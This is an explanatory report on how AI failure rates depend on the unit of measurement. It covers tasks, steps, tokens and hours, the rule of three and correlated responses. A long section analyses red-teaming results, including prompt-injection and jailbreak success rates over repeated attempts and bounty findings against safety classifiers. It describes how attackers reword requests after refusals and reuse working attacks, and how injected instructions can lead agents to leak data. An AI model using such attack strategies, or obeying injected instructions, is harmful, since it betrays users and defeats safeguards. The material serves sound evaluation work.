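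Errors in the human times add to the uncertainty. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Horizons are therefore better evidence of how fast agents are improving than of how often a particular agent will fail.

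A good fit in the middle of the range can't settle the question either. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compares exponential decay in human time with METR's curve on problems from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming puzzles. The two curves rank models in much the same order and give similar horizons.

### When human time and steps diverge

Human time is also a poor guide to how many chances an agent has to fail. In a pilot study by Khanal and colleagues, document-processing tasks that take people 45 to 60 minutes needed as few as 4 to 8 calls to software tools, while software-engineering tasks that take people equally long needed 15 to 25. If each call had an independent 1% chance of a fatal error, a 6-call task would fail about 6% of the time and a 20-call task about 18%, even though both take people about the same time.

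Khanal and colleagues scored agents on the share of each task's parts they completed, giving important parts more weight. In software engineering, the average score fell from 0.90 on tasks of up to 5 minutes to 0.44 on tasks of 2 hours or more. In document processing, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. A failure rate per human-equivalent hour measured on one kind of work would therefore be badly wrong for the other.

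The choice of unit can reverse a conclusion about how errors compound. Khanal and colleagues argue that success falls faster than independent errors would predict. One of their examples is Qwen3 30B, which passed 75.8% of short tasks and 22.2% of long ones. They treat a long task as about four times as long as a short one, so independent errors would predict a success rate of 0.758⁴, or 33%, on long tasks, which is higher than the observed rate.

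But the short tasks take people at most 5 minutes and the long ones at least 30, a ratio of six or more. If the hazard per human minute is constant, the predicted success rate on the long tasks is at most 0.758⁶, or 19%, and the model did better. All ten models beat the prediction on this measure. The evidence for unusually fast decay therefore depends on the assumed number of steps.

A bigger problem for converting step rates is that some models stopped early more often on longer tasks. Khanal and colleagues found that the share of runs in which GLM-4.5 Air stopped before finishing even the first part of the task rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones. For DeepSeek V3 it rose from 2% to 11%. They take this as a sign that errors lead to more errors. But it could equally mean that long tasks are harder from the start, since these runs ended before many mistakes could accumulate.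 In that case a step rate from short tasks would be too low for long ones, even if errors were independent.

### Choosing between conversion and whole-task tests

Conversion is safest when the company needs only an upper limit. Suppose the support service's target is fewer than 1 failed conversation in 1,000. Its rate per response implies that at most 5 in 10,000 conversations fail, so the service meets the target however its failures cluster. If the target were 4.5 in 10,000, that limit would be too high to show whether the service met it, and reviewers would have to count failed conversations. They would find 4 in 10,000, which meets the target.

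The ceiling is valid only if the failure rate per response comes from conversations like the ones in question and reviewers can recognise every failure in a single response. A conversation can also go wrong without any one response being wrong, for example when the chatbot never asks for the order number it needs. The company can check for these problems by using last month's rate per response to predict this month's task failures, separately for short and long tasks. If the predictions become less accurate as tasks get longer, it should stop converting rates per response into rates per task.

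For agents that check and repair their own work, the company should test whole tasks, because a count of mistakes per step includes those the agent later fixes. It should also test whole tasks if the agent carries memory between steps, or if the tasks are much longer or shorter than those used to measure the step rate. The tests should cover the kinds of tasks customers will request, at several lengths, and the company should limit its claim to the lengths it has tested. High reliability targets will require many runs. Repeated attempts by an attacker need a separate analysis, because an attacker can change each attempt after seeing the last one fail.

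If whole tasks are too slow or expensive to run in large numbers, the company can divide them into segments whose results a program or a person can check, and measure how often a segment passes its check despite containing an error. If this happens in 1 segment in 1,000 and a task has 20 segments, at most 2% of tasks will contain such an error. This limit holds even if the errors cluster, but it doesn't cover mistakes in how the segments fit together, so the company still needs to run some whole tasks.

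## Counting exposure when someone is trying to cause the failure

A failure rate from ordinary use applies only when customers aren't looking for failures. Suppose one ordinary query in a million is worded in a way that makes the support chatbot reveal another customer's account details. At 500,000 queries a month, customers would use such a wording by accident about once every two months. Someone who wants the details will search for a wording that works, so its share of ordinary traffic is a poor guide to how soon they will find it.

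Attackers also decide how many attempts to make. An attacker who gets a refusal may reword the request and try again, so a correct refusal can increase the exposure. Once an attempt succeeds, the attacker can reuse the wording on other accounts or publish it. The failure rate among people who have the wording may then be close to 100%, even though the chatbot hasn't changed.

Developers measure a system's resistance to attack by *red-teaming*, in which people or programs attack it with the developer's permission. Most published figures concern two kinds of attack. A *jailbreak* gets a model to produce something its safeguards should block. A *prompt injection* is an instruction that an attacker hides in material an agent will read, such as a web page or an email, hoping the agent will obey it.

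### Units for attacks

| Unit | What testers count | What the rate hides |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt | Successful attempts, divided by all attempts | Whether the successes all came from a few weak spots |
| Scenario within *k* attempts | Scenarios in which at least one of *k* attempts succeeded, divided by all scenarios | Whether the attack worked once or every time |
| Thousand red-team queries | Separate vulnerabilities found, per thousand queries that testers sent | The testers' skill, and how many queries went into developing each attack |
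| Red-team hour | Separate vulnerabilities found, per hour that testers worked | The testers' skill, and how many queries they or their tools sent in an hour |

A *scenario* here is one test situation with one goal for the attacker, such as getting an email assistant to forward a private file. The first two units count successes against particular scenarios, while the last two usually count reusable attack methods, which are far rarer and do more damage.

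An attempt also needs a definition. Anthropic points out in its system card for Claude Opus 4.8 that a single hidden instruction on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads the page. If 1,000 agents read it, the attacker has made one attempt if we count pages and 1,000 if we count readings. At a success rate of 0.2% per reading, the page would compromise two agents on average. But if the agents were identical and doing the same job, it might compromise nearly all of them or none.

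Captions can also make one unit look like another. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 as a browser agent by giving an automated attacker 100 attempts in each test environment, and reported an attack success rate of 1.4% with its improved safeguards. This is the share of attacks the model encountered that succeeded, but a reader could mistake it for the share of environments broken within 100 attempts. If the model encountered all 100 attacks in each environment, the attacker could have broken as few as 1.4% of environments, if every attack in those succeeded, or as many as 100%.

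### Testing whether attempts are independent

If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the compounding formula would turn a rate per attempt into a rate within *k* attempts. Some developers publish both rates, so readers can check whether the formula holds.

The security firm Gray Swan has tested agents with attacks that had already worked against several models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% within 10 attempts and 63% within 100. Anthropic later replaced this benchmark because its newer models were close to the best possible score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports success rates within 1 and 15 attempts on a newer Gray Swan benchmark with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks.

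| Model | Success on one attempt | Number of attempts | Success expected if attempts are independent | Success observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |

The formula's estimate is too high in every row, which differences between scenarios would explain. Suppose that Opus 4.5 never failed in 37% of scenarios and failed on 7.5% of attempts in the rest. The average would be 4.7% per attempt, with 34% of scenarios broken within 10 attempts and 63% within 100, almost exactly what Gray Swan found. After the first 10 attempts, more and more of the remaining attempts go to scenarios in which the model never fails.

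Other mixtures could fit three numbers about as well. We can't distinguish a scenario that never fails from one that fails on 1 attempt in 10,000 by making 100 attempts at each. An attacker who made 10,000 attempts at the second kind would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. So the levelling-off at 63% doesn't show that the other scenarios are safe from a more persistent attacker.

For Opus 5 the gap is small, and rounding accounts for some of it. A published rate of 0.2% could be anything from 0.15% to 0.25%, which would put the expected rate within 15 attempts between 2.2% and 3.7%. One weak scenario out of 28 could also produce both published rates. If 5.6% of attempts succeeded in that scenario and none succeeded in the others, the averages would be 0.2% on one attempt and 2.1% within 15.

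The same pattern appears directly in the results of Anthropic's test of Opus 5 as an agent operating a computer. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. Of those 2,800 attempts, 15 (0.54%) succeeded, all in the same scenario. If every attempt had independently had a 0.54% chance of success, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about 9 of the 14 scenarios.

Learning has the opposite effect. An attacker who improves with each refusal has a better chance on the fiftieth attempt than on the first, so extrapolating from the first attempt alone could underestimate the chance of success over many attempts. The cards don't always show whether the success rate changes between attempts. In a test of coding agents, Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 labels 7.03% as the success rate for "1 attempt", while the card for Opus 5 gives the same 7.03% as the share of all 200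 attempts per scenario that succeeded. If it is an average over all the attempts, the success rate on the first attempt may have been higher or lower.

The choice of unit also affects how far apart two models seem. A single attempt was about 15 times as likely to succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol as against Opus 5, but an attacker with 15 attempts was only 10 times as likely to succeed. The comparison is also uneven because Anthropic tested the Claude models without additional safeguards, while the other models were tested through their public services, which may have had some.

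These results date from July 2026. Anthropic has since tested Claude Mythos 5.1 for prompt injection. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the system card for a newer model, which also covers prompt injection.

### Attempts and scenarios side by side

For the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic had professional red-teamers devise attacks on browser agents and ran the attacks in 129 environments, 10 times in each. It published results in both units for every model. The following results are for models that reason before acting. The last column shows the result of applying the compounding formula to the rate per attempt.

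| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Environments broken within 10 attempts | Expected if attempts are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, no safeguards | 31.5% | 62.8% | 98% |
| Opus 4.7, no safeguards | 40.0% | 78.3% | 99% |
| Sonnet 4.6, no safeguards | 50.7% | 76.0% | 99.9% |
| Mythos Preview, no safeguards | 5.9% | 14.0% | 46% |
| Opus 4.8, with safeguards | 0.5% | 3.9% | 5% |
| Opus 4.7, with safeguards | 4.2% | 12.4% | 35% |
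| Sonnet 4.6, with safeguards | 23.6% | 46.5% | 93% |
| Mythos Preview, with safeguards | 2.4% | 6.2% | 22% |

Without safeguards, Sonnet 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.7 per attempt but slightly better per environment. The difference per environment is only about 3 of the 129 environments, so it could easily be chance. The difference per attempt is larger, and it arises because attacks that worked at least once on Sonnet 4.6 succeeded about two-thirds of the time, compared with about half the time for Opus 4.7.

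The measured benefit of the safeguards also depends on the unit. For Opus 4.8, they cut successful attempts by a factor of about 60 and broken environments by a factor of 16. Without safeguards, about 5 of the 10 attempts succeeded in the average broken environment. With them, only about 6 attempts succeeded in total, across 5 environments. The formula's estimate is close in that row because so few environments failed twice, but this is little evidence of how accurate it would be over 100 attempts.

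None of these comparisons is entirely fair to Opus 4.7, because the red-teamers developed their attacks against that model. Anthropic then reused the attacks on the other models, which may have their own weaknesses that nobody looked for. The rate per attempt also excludes attacks that a model never viewed, so an agent doesn't get a lower rate by failing to reach the hidden instruction.

A company should choose between the two units according to how much damage each success does. If one success does all the damage, as when an agent sends a password to an attacker, the share of scenarios broken matters more. If every success does about the same damage, as with fraudulent refunds, the company needs the rate per attempt too. The number of attempts should match what an attacker could make in practice. For a service that locks an account after five suspicious requests, success within five attempts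 is a sensible measure if attackers can't simply open more accounts.

The rate per scenario can give too much weight to a rare success. When Anthropic added safeguards to Opus 4.8 as a computer-use agent, the share of attempts that succeeded fell from 7.14% to 5.11%, but the number of scenarios broken rose from 7 to 8 out of 14. One scenario went from 0 successes in 200 attempts to 1. Each scenario changes the share broken by about 7 percentage points, and Anthropic found no statistically significant change in that share.

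Competitions need further rules about what to count. Anthropic and Gray Swan ran a one-week contest for the Opus 4.8 card in which red-teamers won prizes for successful prompt injections in 12 scenarios. They divided successes by all submitted attempts, but each person could submit only one successful attack per scenario on each model. This limit kept people from raising the rate by repeating an attack that worked, but it also made the rate depend on both how easy the models were to break and how long unsuccessful participants kept trying.

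### One vulnerability in 198,000 queries

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, which studies filters that read each response in the context of the full conversation, uses a much larger unit of failure. Anthropic's researchers paid red-teamers to look for jailbreaks that worked across eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted a *high-risk vulnerability* when one attack got answers to more than five of the eight, each with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

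Red-teamers sent about 198,000 queries to the final version of the system, which the paper calls production-grade, over an estimated 1,736 hours of work, and found one such vulnerability. That is 0.005 vulnerabilities per thousand queries, or 0.6 per thousand hours.

One finding is weak evidence for either rate. If the true average for that much testing were 4.74 vulnerabilities, red-teamers would find one or none only 5% of the time, so 4.74 is the 95% upper bound on the average. That makes the upper bounds on the rates 0.024 per thousand queries (1 in about 42,000) and 2.7 per thousand hours (1 in about 370). This calculation assumes that findings arrive independently at a constant rate. The real uncertainty is greater, because red-teamers differ in skill and many of their queries are small changes to earlier ones.

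The researchers tested four versions of the system:

| Version | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Vulnerabilities per thousand queries | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 27 hours on average for the 4 that answered every question |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 100 hours for the 1 that answered every question |
| Two-stage | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 33 hours on average |
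| Production-grade | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 30 hours |

The production-grade version ranks first by vulnerabilities found per query, but behind both the exchange classifier and the two-stage version by average time to discovery. It ranks first again by the shortest time to any discovery, which was 30 hours. But the shortest time tends to fall as red-teamers find more vulnerabilities, so this measure favours the production-grade version, in which they found only one. The researchers chose the rate per query as their main measure because they expected the other measures to depend more on the amount of testing.

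Time to discovery is also very different from hours per discovery. The successful red-teamer reported 30 hours of work on the production-grade version. The other 1,700 or so hours, which produced no high-risk vulnerability, count in the rate per hour but not in the time to discovery. The 30 hours are more useful to a company estimating how long a capable attacker needs, while the 1,736 hours are more useful for estimating how many discoveries a large group of attackers is likely to make.

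Even the ranking by queries is uncertain. If the last-generation and production-grade versions were equally hard to break, a result at least as favourable to the newer one would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The researchers also changed the test for the two later versions, raising the maximum reward to $35,000, replacing four of the eight questions and giving red-teamers sample questions with grading guides. These changes probably made the red-teamers more effective per query, in which case the later versions are harder to break than their rates suggest.

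Who does the testing matters at least as much. None of the five vulnerabilities found in the two-stage version produced answers to every question in the detail the researchers required. But experts outside the bounty programme, using automated tools and substantial effort, found attacks that worked on every question. The 569,000 queries exclude their work, so the published rate describes the programme's participants rather than the best available attackers.

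The query count depends on which users are included. The researchers counted queries only from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, because some people might have joined the programme to use the model for other purposes. Including everyone would have added queries without adding vulnerabilities, making every version look safer.

### What a rate per hour of operation would require

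A red-team hour is an hour someone spends trying to break the system, while an ordinary hour of service may include none of that effort or a great deal. The 1,736 hours of testing on the production-grade version therefore don't mean that a service with the same safeguards would run for 1,736 hours between failures. A company also can't multiply the red-team rate per query by its total traffic. At 500,000 queries a month, a rate of 0.005 per thousand queries would give 2.5 new vulnerabilities a month, but this assumes that every customer is trying to break the system as a paid red-teamer would.

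To make the conversion, the company would have to estimate how much skilled effort attackers put in, how long a working attack lasts before somebody fixes the vulnerability, and how often people use it in the meantime. Suppose the support service has a filter as hard to break as the production-grade version, and that attackers comparable to the red-teamers spend 100 hours a month on it. They would find a vulnerability about every 17 months. If people used each one 50 times before the company fixed it, the service would average one failure in 250 service hours. At the upper confidence bound, the rate would be one in 53. Doubling the attackers' effort or the number of uses per vulnerability would double both rates.

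Almost no month would match that average, because the service might go more than a year without a failure of this kind and then have 50 in a few weeks. A jailbreak resembles the seized relief valve in this respect. The company can reduce the damage by finding and closing vulnerabilities sooner, even if attackers discover them just as often.

Persistence matters for attacks on single scenarios as well. If 10 people a month each attack a different scenario and stop after a success or 10 attempts, the Opus 4.5 figures imply 3.4 successes a month. If each person makes up to 100 attempts, they imply 6.3. Multiplying the maximum of 1,000 attempts by 4.7% would give 47 successes, which is correct only if people keep attacking after they succeed.

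Total hours don't measure persistence either. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 described more than 5,000 hours of red-teaming by over 400 outside testers, according to VentureBeat. They averaged about 12 hours each, less than half the time the successful red-teamer needed against the production-grade classifiers. Testers who each work for 12 hours may find many easy weaknesses but miss one that takes a single person a week to find.

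Real attackers may be less successful than testers. Anthropic describes its automated tests as deliberately generous to the attacker, who can optimise attacks against the test scenarios and make many attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know exactly how a company has set up its agent, and repeated attempts make them more likely to be noticed. But they can share what they find, and they aren't limited to a week or a fixed number of queries.

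The number of attackers also depends on the system's defences. A published jailbreak attracts people who couldn't have found one themselves, while attackers may switch to another company's chatbot if a filter blocks everything they try. The number of attacks on an old system is therefore a poor estimate of the number on its replacement. A company can record how many accounts make suspicious requests, how many attempts each makes before stopping, and how long known attacks worked before staff blocked them. These records will omit attackers who succeeded without raising suspicion, and one person with ten accounts will appear as ten people.

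## Working out how much testing each unit requires

A month without failures puts an upper limit on how often a service is likely to fail, but it doesn't prove that the service never fails. The limit depends on how many units of use the month contained, so the company has to choose the unit before it can say how much testing it needs.

### The rule of three

In the independent-trial model, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which shrinks as the failure probability *p* grows. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. This is called the *rule of three*. It also applies to hours, because under the constant-rate model *t* hours without a failure give a bound of 3/*t*. For 99%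 confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

By the same rule, the shortest test that can support a target failure rate has a length, in the chosen unit, of 3 divided by that rate. To support Zhao's threshold of severe failures in 2.5% of billing-dispute conversations, a test needs about 120 of those conversations with no severe failure. A target of one failure per million responses requires 3 million responses without a failure, or six months of the support service's traffic.

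A target of one failure in a billion trials needs 3 billion failure-free trials. One machine would take about 342,000 years to run for 3 billion hours, but a large chatbot could answer 3 billion queries in days. OpenAI had more than a billion active users by July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). If they averaged one query a day, they would send 3 billion in about three days.

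Those three days of traffic would be too few to show that the chatbot meets aviation's target. If its conversations ran at the support service's pace of 50 responses an hour, 3 billion responses would take 60 million conversation hours, and the bound would be 1 failure in 20 million hours. Showing a rate of at most one failure in a billion conversation hours would require 150 billion responses, which would take five months at a billion queries a day and 25,000 years at the support service's volume.

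These are minimum figures, because a service has to be much better than its target to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure rate is half the target, it will pass the test without a failure only 22% of the time. If its rate is a tenth of the target, it will pass 74% of the time. Allowing one failure raises the 74% to 92%, but the test has to be about 60% longer, since the bound with one failure is 4.74/*n*. Before the test starts, the company must decide how many failures to allow, or it could keep extending the test until the result looked good.

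### Two arguments from 1993

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a 1 in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure is 10 billion hours, or about 1.1 million years for a single copy. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years, and Butler and Finelli thought that testers could rarely afford more than ten.

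They also converted the target into a rate per input, using the compounding formula. A flight-control program that reads its sensors ten times a second handles 360,000 inputs in ten hours, so it may fail on at most 2.8 inputs in a quadrillion. The fewer inputs a system receives per hour, the looser this limit becomes and the less testing it needs. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the average wait for a first failure depends on how often inputs arrive in real use:

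| One input every | Average test time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| Tenth of a second | 1.14 million years |
| Second | 114,000 years |
| Minute | 1,900 years |
| Hour | 32 years |
| Day | 1.3 years |
| Month | 16 days |

Testing is much more practical for a safety function that rarely has to act. Testers need 30,000 successful demands to show that such a function meets the SIL 4 limit of 1 failure in 10,000 demands, and they may be able to simulate those in days. Showing that a system meets the SIL 4 limit per hour takes 300 million hours, or 34,000 years on one machine. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4 but recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

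Butler and Finelli did not find the bottom rows of the table very reassuring, because testers can't choose how often a system receives inputs, slow systems usually take longer to process each one, and somebody has to judge whether each output is correct. A chatbot that gives 50 responses per conversation hour falls close to the table's row for one input a minute.

They also found no way round the problem by combining several programs. If three versions of a program each fail on 1 input in a million, the system fails only when two fail together, and it receives one input a second, then it would fail about once in 100 million hours if the versions failed independently. It could fail as often as once in 100 hours if they tended to fail on the same inputs. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 separately written versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often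 than independence would predict. For a very reliable system, checking independence directly takes as long as testing the system itself, because shared failures are just as rare as system failures.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar limit by calculating how likely a system that has not yet failed is to keep running without failure. For an assessor who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, a system that has run for *t*₀ hours without failing has a *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*) chance of running for another *t* hours without failing. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is even, and the chance of another billion is about 1 in a million. The assessor would need to have seen a billion failure-free hours for the chance of another billion to be even.

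An assessor may have other reasons for confidence, such as the development method's good record. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded on all of *n* earlier products, the chance that it succeeds on the next is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so ten successes out of ten give only 92%. An assessor who wants to conclude from a 1,000-hour test that the system has an even chance of lasting a million hours essentially has to believe that before the test.

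They accepted that very reliable software exists. Telephone switches in the US had reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year, and records from many copies in service demonstrated this. Their argument is about what anyone can know before the software goes into use. A chatbot company with a billion users is in a better position than they were, but only after release.

### Driverless cars and parallel testing

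Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, did the same calculation for driverless cars, with miles as the unit. Human drivers in the US caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

Measuring a failure rate takes much longer than putting an upper limit on it. To estimate the rate to within 20%, at 95% confidence, a tester needs to observe about 96 failures. At the human death rate, observing that many would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 400 years for the same fleet. Frequent failures are much easier to measure. The support service had 50 failed responses in a month, which is enough to estimate its failure rate to within about 28% if the failures are independent.

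Driverless cars have since covered almost the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Its cars had about 3 crashes that caused serious injury or death, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance in the same areas. This is strong evidence about serious crashes but weaker evidence about deaths alone, because we would expect only about 3 deaths over that distance at the national rate for human drivers.

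Waymo's record is also a partial answer to the 1993 argument. If failures arrive at a constant rate, 1,000 cars driving for an hour give as much evidence as one car driving for 1,000 hours, and a company with a large enough fleet can collect centuries of driving in a year. Copies of a language model are far cheaper than cars or flight computers, so running many at once can produce amounts of exposure that Butler and Finelli ruled out. But Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't drive enough miles before releasing the cars, and Waymo collected its miles by carrying passengers. A chatbot company that relies on live traffic is likewise testing on its customers, which may be acceptable for wrong refund amounts but not for failures that could kill someone.

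### Correlated responses

The rule of three needs independent trials, but the support service's failures cluster within conversations. To see how much this matters, give each response a score of 1 if it fails and 0 if it doesn't, and let *v* be the variance of one score. In a conversation with *m* independent responses, the variance of the total is *mv*. If every pair of responses has correlation ρ (rho), each of the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs adds ρ*v*, and the variance becomes

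*mv* + *m*(*m* − 1)ρ*v* = *mv*[1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].

The estimate is therefore as uncertain as one from a smaller sample of independent responses. The size of that smaller sample, called the *effective sample size*, is the actual number of responses divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

With 5 responses per conversation and a correlation of 0.8, the factor is 1 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.2. For rare failures, a correlation of 0.8 means that when one response in a conversation fails, each of the others has about an 80% chance of failing too. The support service's 500,000 responses therefore provide about as much information as 119,000 independent ones.

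| Correlation between responses | Factor | Effective sample size | Bound after a month with no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 500,000 | 6 in a million |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 357,000 | 8.4 in a million |
| 0.8 | 4.2 | 119,000 | 25 in a million |
| 1 | 5 | 100,000 | 30 in a million |

The company can't estimate the correlation from a month with no failures, so it has to use an earlier month. In the month when the service had 50 failed responses in 40 conversations, the correlation was between 0.1 and 0.23, depending on how many conversations contained two or more failures. That gives a factor of 1.4 to 1.9, and a correlation of 0.8 would be a pessimistic assumption for this service. When there are failures to analyse, the company can correct for the correlation by calculating *clustered standard errors* from the data. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues describe an Anthropic report by Miller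 that recommends them for testing language models.

Conversations with the same user may be correlated too, and the same formula applies with all the responses to one user as the group. The most serious correlation is across all the responses in the service. Suppose that in one month out of 100, on average, somebody puts a wrong refund policy into the chatbot's instructions. In that month 1% of responses fail, and no responses fail in any other month. The long-run failure rate is 1 in 10,000 responses. But in 99 months out of 100, the company will see no failures in 500,000 responses, and the rule of three will give an upper bound of 6 in a million, about 17 times lower than the true rate.

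The correlation ρ between responses in the same month is only about 0.01 in this example, but it applies to all 500,000 of them, so the month provides about as much information as 100 independent responses. More traffic wouldn't help, because the effective sample size of a group can't exceed 1/ρ, however large the group is. This is the main weakness of running copies in parallel. Copies of one model with the same instructions share most of their faults, and a billion queries in a day test the service under only that day's conditions.

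### Faults that need a long run

Testing many copies in parallel can also miss a fault that takes time to appear. Suppose a monitoring agent stops detecting alerts after 500 hours, when its memory fills up. A company that runs 1,000 copies for 100 hours each collects 100,000 hours without a failure. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 1 failure in 33,000 hours, even though every copy would have failed at hour 500. Running ten copies for 1,000 hours each would have revealed the fault with a tenth of the exposure.

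The same applies to a chatbot whose answers get worse late in long conversations, since a billion five-response conversations contain no fiftieth response. Agents succeed less often on longer tasks, which is another reason to expect this kind of problem. Butler and Finelli point out that when the failure rate changes over time, testers have to measure it at each stage by putting the system into a state it might have reached by then. This is fairly easy for a language model, because testers can load a long conversation or a nearly full memory and start from there. They will still miss faults that depend on a history they didn't think to include.

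### Updates that restart the count

A failure-free record applies only to the version that produced it. Littlewood and Strigini argue that an attempt to fix a fault could introduce a worse one, and that the only way to be confident it hasn't is to run the new version for a long time without a failure. If the support service changes its model or instructions every month and restarts its count each time, it can never show a failure rate below 6 in a million responses, even if it runs for ten years without a failure.

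Large chatbots have the same problem. At a billion responses a day, a chatbot would need five months of unchanged service to reach 150 billion, but OpenAI released both GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra in 2026. Zhao cites a study by Chen and colleagues that found large differences in behaviour between versions of ChatGPT only months apart. Waymo's miles must also have been driven on many software versions, and the company uses a separate safety process to judge whether each release is ready.

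Throwing away all earlier evidence after a small change seems too strict, since a new greeting is unlikely to affect refund calculations. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 post to a mailing list on system safety, describes research that adds evidence from driving to people's earlier confidence in a car, and later work that allows for changes to the car or its use. But the post warns that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that the conclusion depends heavily on that earlier confidence. A company that wants to carry evidence over should say what changed and why the change couldn't affect the failures in question. Rerunning a fixed set of old queries on both versions can help check this.

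### The cost of judging

Only responses that somebody has judged count towards *n*. If reviewers read 10,000 of the month's 500,000 responses and find nothing wrong, the bound is 3 in 10,000, not 6 in a million. At one minute per response, reading all 500,000 would take more than 8,000 hours, and reading 3 billion would take 50 million hours.

A model can do the judging much more cheaply. TechSpot's *OpenAI reaches one billion active users as it cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) lists one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, at $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. If the judge reads 2,000 tokens and writes 100 for each response, judging the support service's responses for the month costs about $260, and judging 3 billion responses costs about $1.6 million. If the judge wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 good responses, people will also have to check 500 false alarms for the month, or 3 million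 for the larger test.

If the judge catches only a share *s* of failures, the rule of three's bound rises from 3/*n* to 3/(*sn*), so a judge that catches 80% raises the month's bound from 6 to 7.5 in a million. If the company relies on customers to complain, and they signal only 21% of failures, as Potts and Sudhof's analysis of conversations suggests, a month without complaints gives a bound of 29 in a million. A judge that makes the same errors as the chatbot will miss them however many responses the company tests.

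### The support service with no failures

Suppose that reviewers judged every response in the month, missed nothing and found no failures. The rule of three then gives these bounds:

| Unit | Exposure in the month | 95% upper bound | Failure-free time needed to show one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 100,000,000 | 3 in 100 million | 2.5 years |
| Response | 500,000 | 6 in a million | 500 years |
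| Conversation | 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 2,500 years |
| User-month | 50,000 | 6 in 100,000 | 5,000 years |
| Conversation hour | 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 25,000 years |
| Service hour | 720 | 1 in 240 | 342,000 years |

The bound per token is about 140,000 times smaller than the bound per service hour, although both come from the same failure-free month. Every bound in the table allows an average of three failures a month. Dividing three by 100 million tokens gives a smaller number than dividing it by 720 hours, so the smallest unit always makes the system look most reliable.

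The rows differ in what the three failures are. The response row allows three failed responses a month, a figure that is correct only if responses fail independently. The conversation row allows three failed conversations, which could contain up to 15 failed responses. The user row allows three affected users, who at average use would receive about 30 responses between them. Counting in larger units supports a weaker claim about responses but assumes less independence among them.

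A company can justify using the testing figure for a small unit when its target failure rate uses that unit, each unit can do harm by itself, and failures in different units are nearly independent. A filter that screens unrelated requests might meet these conditions. The token figure would suit a fault like the stray Thai characters in Anthropic's model output, but not wrong billing advice.

The company can defend a bound of 6 in a million responses for the support service only if it has evidence that the correlation within conversations is close to zero, and data from the earlier month suggest that it isn't. Without a reliable estimate of the correlation, the company can use its 100,000 conversations as the number of trials and report a bound of 3 in 100,000 responses. That bound holds however strongly the responses within a conversation are correlated, as long as the conversations are independent.

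## Checking whether the verdict depends on the unit

Changing the unit changes the size of a failure rate, and it can also change which of two systems looks safer. Two companies could test the same two agents on the same jobs, find the same failures, and buy different agents because one company measured failures per task and the other measured failures per hour.

### When a ranking reverses

Suppose system A has *r*ᴀ failures per token and uses *m*ᴀ tokens per task, while system B has *r*ʙ failures per token and uses *m*ʙ. The average number of failures per task is then *r*ᴀ*m*ᴀ for A and *r*ʙ*m*ʙ for B. If A is better per token, *r*ʙ/*r*ᴀ is greater than 1. A is still worse per task if *r*ᴀ*m*ᴀ is greater than *r*ʙ*m*ʙ, which rearranges to

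*m*ᴀ/*m*ʙ > *r*ʙ/*r*ᴀ.

If system A fails half as often per token as system B, it fails more often per task once it uses more than twice as many tokens per task as B. The same reasoning applies to any small unit and any larger one that contains it, such as claims and responses or hours and tasks. The ranking can't reverse if both systems use the same number of small units per large unit.

The condition compares average numbers of failures. The share of tasks that fail also depends on how failures are spread across tasks. If A's failures tend to occur several to a task, A could average more failures per task than B but fail a smaller share of tasks.

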